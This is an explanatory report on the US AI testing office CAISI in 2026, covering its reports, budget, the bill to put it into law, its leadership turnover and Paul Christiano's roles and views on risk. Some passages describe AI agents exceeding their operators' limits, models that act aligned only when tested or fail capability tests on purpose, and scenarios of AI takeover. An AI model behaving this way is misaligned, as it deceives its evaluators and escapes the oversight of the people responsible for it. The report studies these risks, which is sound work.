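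The reports support Khanna's claim. The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on capabilities, agent security and safeguards but none on political content, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. But the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation had also left out political content a month before the June order to stop publishing, so the order cannot be the whole explanation. A small staff may have put hacking first, or officials may have lost interest in political content.

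The autumn guidance covered an area that Lutnick's six tasks had barely touched. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with "control incidents," in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator has set. It offers ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including monitoring them, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting and notifying the government. These are practical measures against loss of control, and they cover American developers' own models. In November, NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until February 22, 2027. The draft gives advice on measuring "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Uplift matters in biosecurity, for example, because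 a model's exam scores don't show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Money, staff and the British comparison

Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Comparisons with Britain differ because the Associated Press counted only the money from Congress. It put the center's funding at one-eighth of Britain's, while Transformer said UK AISI had almost six times the center's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

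OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. This suggests that the two offices' work differed, but companies decide what goes into those reports, and the center may have passed on findings in confidence. UK AISI also published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, so the two offices' work partly overlapped.

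Money is unlikely to be the only cause. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The American center had what Transformer described as some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but it had much less access to decision-makers.

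### The June export controls and the White House

That weakness showed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its director attended technical meetings with Anthropic. Yet the outcome depended mainly on a contest among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders, according to Transformer. CAISI also played only a marginal part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. The government had relevant test results but seems to have made little use of them.

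By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. Supporters of closer ties to the White House thought they could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument is serious because in June, good technical work had little effect on decisions made elsewhere.

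Critics feared that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such policy. The center's place inside NIST had given it little protection, though, since Cairncross and other officials had already halted its reports in June. An informal arrangement could make such interference harder to trace, because outsiders would not know who had approved or changed a finding. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

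### The bill to give the center a legal basis

The main attempt to settle the center's position was H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee debated and amended it in the last week of June 2026, and it had not passed when Transformer wrote about it in July. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would write the center into law within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center's agreements with companies would remain voluntary, and it would have no power to regulate.

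H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. House rules prevented members from authorizing more. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million. H.R. 9363 would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at higher salaries, which could help the center compete with AI companies for staff.

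The bill would do more for the center's influence. It would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would have given the center a formal way to take part in the June discussions on Anthropic's models.

The proposed legislation would do less for openness. The director would be allowed but not required to publish evaluations, and could not release information from a company without its consent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, so an administration that didn't want evaluations published could choose someone who wouldn't publish them. The center's legal basis would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

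## Who has led the center since, and what became of Paul Christiano?

The office is known to have had a permanent director for only about three of the 22 months after Elizabeth Kelly left on February 5, 2025. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, in April 2026 and dropped him within days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took the job instead and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head.

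Paul Christiano, the institute's original head of AI safety, stayed through the first renaming, but by August 2026 he was working for the center one day a week. In September he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and agreed to keep out of the center's model evaluations.

| Dates | Head of the office | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2025 to April 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
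| A few days in April 2026 | Collin Burns | Chosen as director, but accounts differ on whether he took office |
| Late April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Director |
| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Acting director, while also running NIST |

### Fourteen months without a named director

Public sources do not show who ran the office between Kelly's exit and April 2026. NIST had no permanent director either, and five days after Kelly left, Axios (2025) reported that Trump had not nominated one. Craig Burkhardt became NIST's deputy director in January 2025 and also served as acting director, according to the Commerce Department's *Craig Burkhardt*. He was therefore responsible for the institute as part of NIST, but he may not have managed it himself.

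Two NIST presentations give only hints about who has led the center. In June 2025, NIST (2025) listed new acting heads for several of its offices, including its communications laboratory and its standards coordination office, just before introducing CAISI, but it listed nobody for the center. On March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) briefed its outside advisory committee on AI and listed Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, as the center's representative. That is weak evidence that Kane was in charge, because the other people listed were not the heads of their organizations.

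The center kept working during the gap. By March 2026 it was chairing a task force on AI and national security that included the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It had also received about 400 responses to a request for advice on securing AI agents. NIST ended the briefing by asking the committee how to speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers." Within a month, the Commerce Department had picked an AI researcher to run the center and then reversed the decision.

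### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a 2022 paper, he and three colleagues looked for ways to extract a language model's knowledge from its internal activity, without relying on its answers. His LinkedIn profile put him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. He would have gone from working at a company whose models the center tests to running the center.

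Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on April 23 that, according to the Commerce Department, Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said Burns would leave the center, but a correction removed that claim.

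Other reports describe a dismissal. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also gave his Anthropic ties as the reason and said he had lasted four days.

These accounts may describe the same few days, since a new federal employee can hold a job while still completing the paperwork. They differ more on the reason. The Post's reason is specific and fits the politics of the time, whereas "a different direction" explains little. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the government had not cut Anthropic off entirely. Mitchell noted a report that the NSA was using the company's restricted Mythos Preview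 model.

If the White House was surprised, the Commerce Department had either failed to mention Burns's last job or thought it didn't matter. A director who had just left Anthropic also raised an ordinary ethical concern, because he would have overseen tests of its models and its competitors' models, but the department did not give that as its reason.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He came to the center from MITRE, a research nonprofit, where he had been a vice president for nearly four years. His short tenure included the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the instruction to stop publishing, and the export controls on Anthropic's models.

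On July 20, 2026, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason, and CyberScoop received no further details. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks (Axios' *Scoop*).

The department had not described the job as temporary in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director." But the official's account of the search gives the claim some support. Raman had been sworn in at NIST only on June 30, so he must have started looking for Fall's replacement almost as soon as he arrived. This doesn't explain why Fall left before the department had a successor ready.

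Raman was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, where he researched atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. The Senate confirmed him as NIST director on May 18, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), and he took on the center in addition to running NIST. The center kept publishing through the change of leader, releasing its GLM-5.2 assessment three days before the news of Fall's exit and its Kimi K3 report three days after.

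In July the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks." Raman was still leading both organizations in early September, and no permanent appointment appears to have followed. The center's official page listed no director in late November.

His title may also overstate his control. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, when the department replaced Burns with Fall. The timing fits the Post's account of White House involvement, but the report does not connect the two events. The administration was planning to have three unnamed senior officials at the center report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The arrangement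 was soon in doubt because, by November 20, Cairncross was about to be replaced, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* (2026).

There is little public evidence of how AI safety researchers reacted to the turnover. The Daily Signal's April story and Axios' July report relied on officials and unnamed sources but quoted no researchers. The clearest complaint came from Representative Ro Khanna, whose August letter to Lutnick raised the lack of a permanent director. Two weeks after Fall resigned, Christiano, the best-known safety researcher connected with the office, published a long post about his own plans that did not discuss the changes of director.

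### Christiano's appointment and the reported revolt

Christiano's arrival had been controversial. In March 2024, a month before the institute announced his appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it because they feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity and integrity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters give high priority to the risk that AI could cause a global catastrophe. In a 2023 podcast, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10–20%.

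Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's qualifications for some of the institute's work. This reasonably answered doubts about Christiano's ability, but not the concern about objectivity. The size of the revolt is unclear, since the report of it relied on at least two anonymous sources.

Christiano had led research at OpenAI on language model alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. He was one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and launched a project there to test frontier models. That project later became METR, an independent testing organization.

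His job at the institute was also more specific than "head of AI safety" suggests. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his tests were to focus on "capabilities of national security concern," and he would contribute guidance on testing and reducing risks. So national security was central to his work more than a year before Lutnick made it central to the center's written duties. The institute's cautious report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives little support to the fear of bias.

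### From technical lead to part-time adviser

Christiano stayed on after the June 2025 renaming, but sources give him different titles. The most useful sources are his personal website, the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his board appointment, and *Paul Christiano*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Head of AI Safety | NIST |
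| March 2025 | Chief technology officer | Reich |
| Before July 22, 2026 | Technical lead, at both the institute and the center | Christiano |
| July 22, 2026 | Technical advisor | Christiano |
| August 4, 2026 | Special government employee, one day a week | Christiano's announcement of his return to ARC |
| August 2026 | Technical advisor | MATS |
| September 9, 2026 | Senior Tech Advisor | OpenAI Foundation |

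By the summer of 2026, then, Christiano was a part-time adviser. A special government employee is someone an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year, and the status allows specialists to keep jobs elsewhere. He stopped being technical lead sometime between the renaming and July 22, 2026, but the exact date is not public. July 22 is two days after Fall's resignation became known, but Christiano may have changed roles well before then, so the timing is not evidence that one departure caused the other.

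### The return to the Alignment Research Center

Christiano announced on August 4 that he had returned to ARC as executive director, a title he was already using on his website in July. He planned to focus on ARC's research for the next six months while still spending some time advising governments and AI developers, and said he might do more advising later. He said he returned because ARC offered an exceptional opportunity that the safety community undervalued. He did not criticize the center, and mentioned his job there only in a footnote.

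ARC is trying to explain how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behavior. Researchers would use such an explanation to predict how the network would behave in situations unlike its training, and could then change the training to prevent bad behavior before it appeared. Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete.

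He wanted a backup because he saw a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He meant that developers could no longer use those methods to get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. He put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about the same level, partly by coincidence. Developers might allow a takeover by badly using methods that were good enough in principle, or researchers might replace failed methods in time to prevent one.

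Christiano wrote that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, so a model that wanted to be used as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every test. He did not apply this argument to the center, but it matters for any office that tests models, because tests of good behavior would be least reliable for the models that most needed them. Tests of hacking or biology skills are less affected because they measure what a model can do, but a model could still fail them on purpose.

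### The OpenAI board and the recusal

On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's operating company, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* overstated his role at the company by describing him as joining both boards. It also reported that he "served" as an adviser to the center, which suggests he had left. He had evidently kept the job, since the Foundation described it in the present tense and explained how he would handle the conflict of interest.

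Under that arrangement, Christiano would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." The first part is a normal requirement, since federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organization on whose board they sit. The recusal from evaluations goes further, because it also covers models from Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers. This makes sense because the center often compares other developers' models with OpenAI's, so a test of a competitor's model can make OpenAI look better or worse.

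The recusal excludes Christiano from the main work NIST hired him to do. He could still advise on research, recruiting technical staff, and general guidance such as the October advice about AI agents that break their operators' limits. It is unclear how far the recusal restricts even this work, since guidance for AI developers affects OpenAI, and a new testing method is only useful if someone eventually uses it in an evaluation. It is not publicly known what he has worked on at the center since September, or whether he was still there in December.

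The administration seems to have treated Christiano's ties to OpenAI very differently from Burns's ties to Anthropic, if the press reports about Burns are right. But the jobs also differed, because an adviser who works one day a week can avoid evaluations more easily than a director, who could hardly do so while running an office whose main task is evaluating models.

### Christiano on risk in November 2026

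That autumn, Christiano gave a much more urgent account of the risks in an interview published on November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Patel wrongly introduced him as the former head of the whole institute; Kelly was its director. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the center or OpenAI's board.

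The 10% figure covers only one year, so it is consistent with the 20–30% he gave in August, but it means he expected a large share of the danger to come soon. His main worry was that AI systems would do more and more of the research needed to improve AI, making progress too fast for people to control. He doubted that current risk assessment and governance were mature enough to detect when things began to go wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling it "an urgent priority" to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or 12 months away. Measuring such capabilities is close to the center's job, although he did not say in that passage who should do it.

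His most concrete proposal was that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary might steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem could take six to 12 months. He acknowledged that few people shared his view.

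Christiano can press OpenAI on this through the Foundation's safety committee, which oversees the company's security. His recusal prevents him from working on OpenAI's security through the center.
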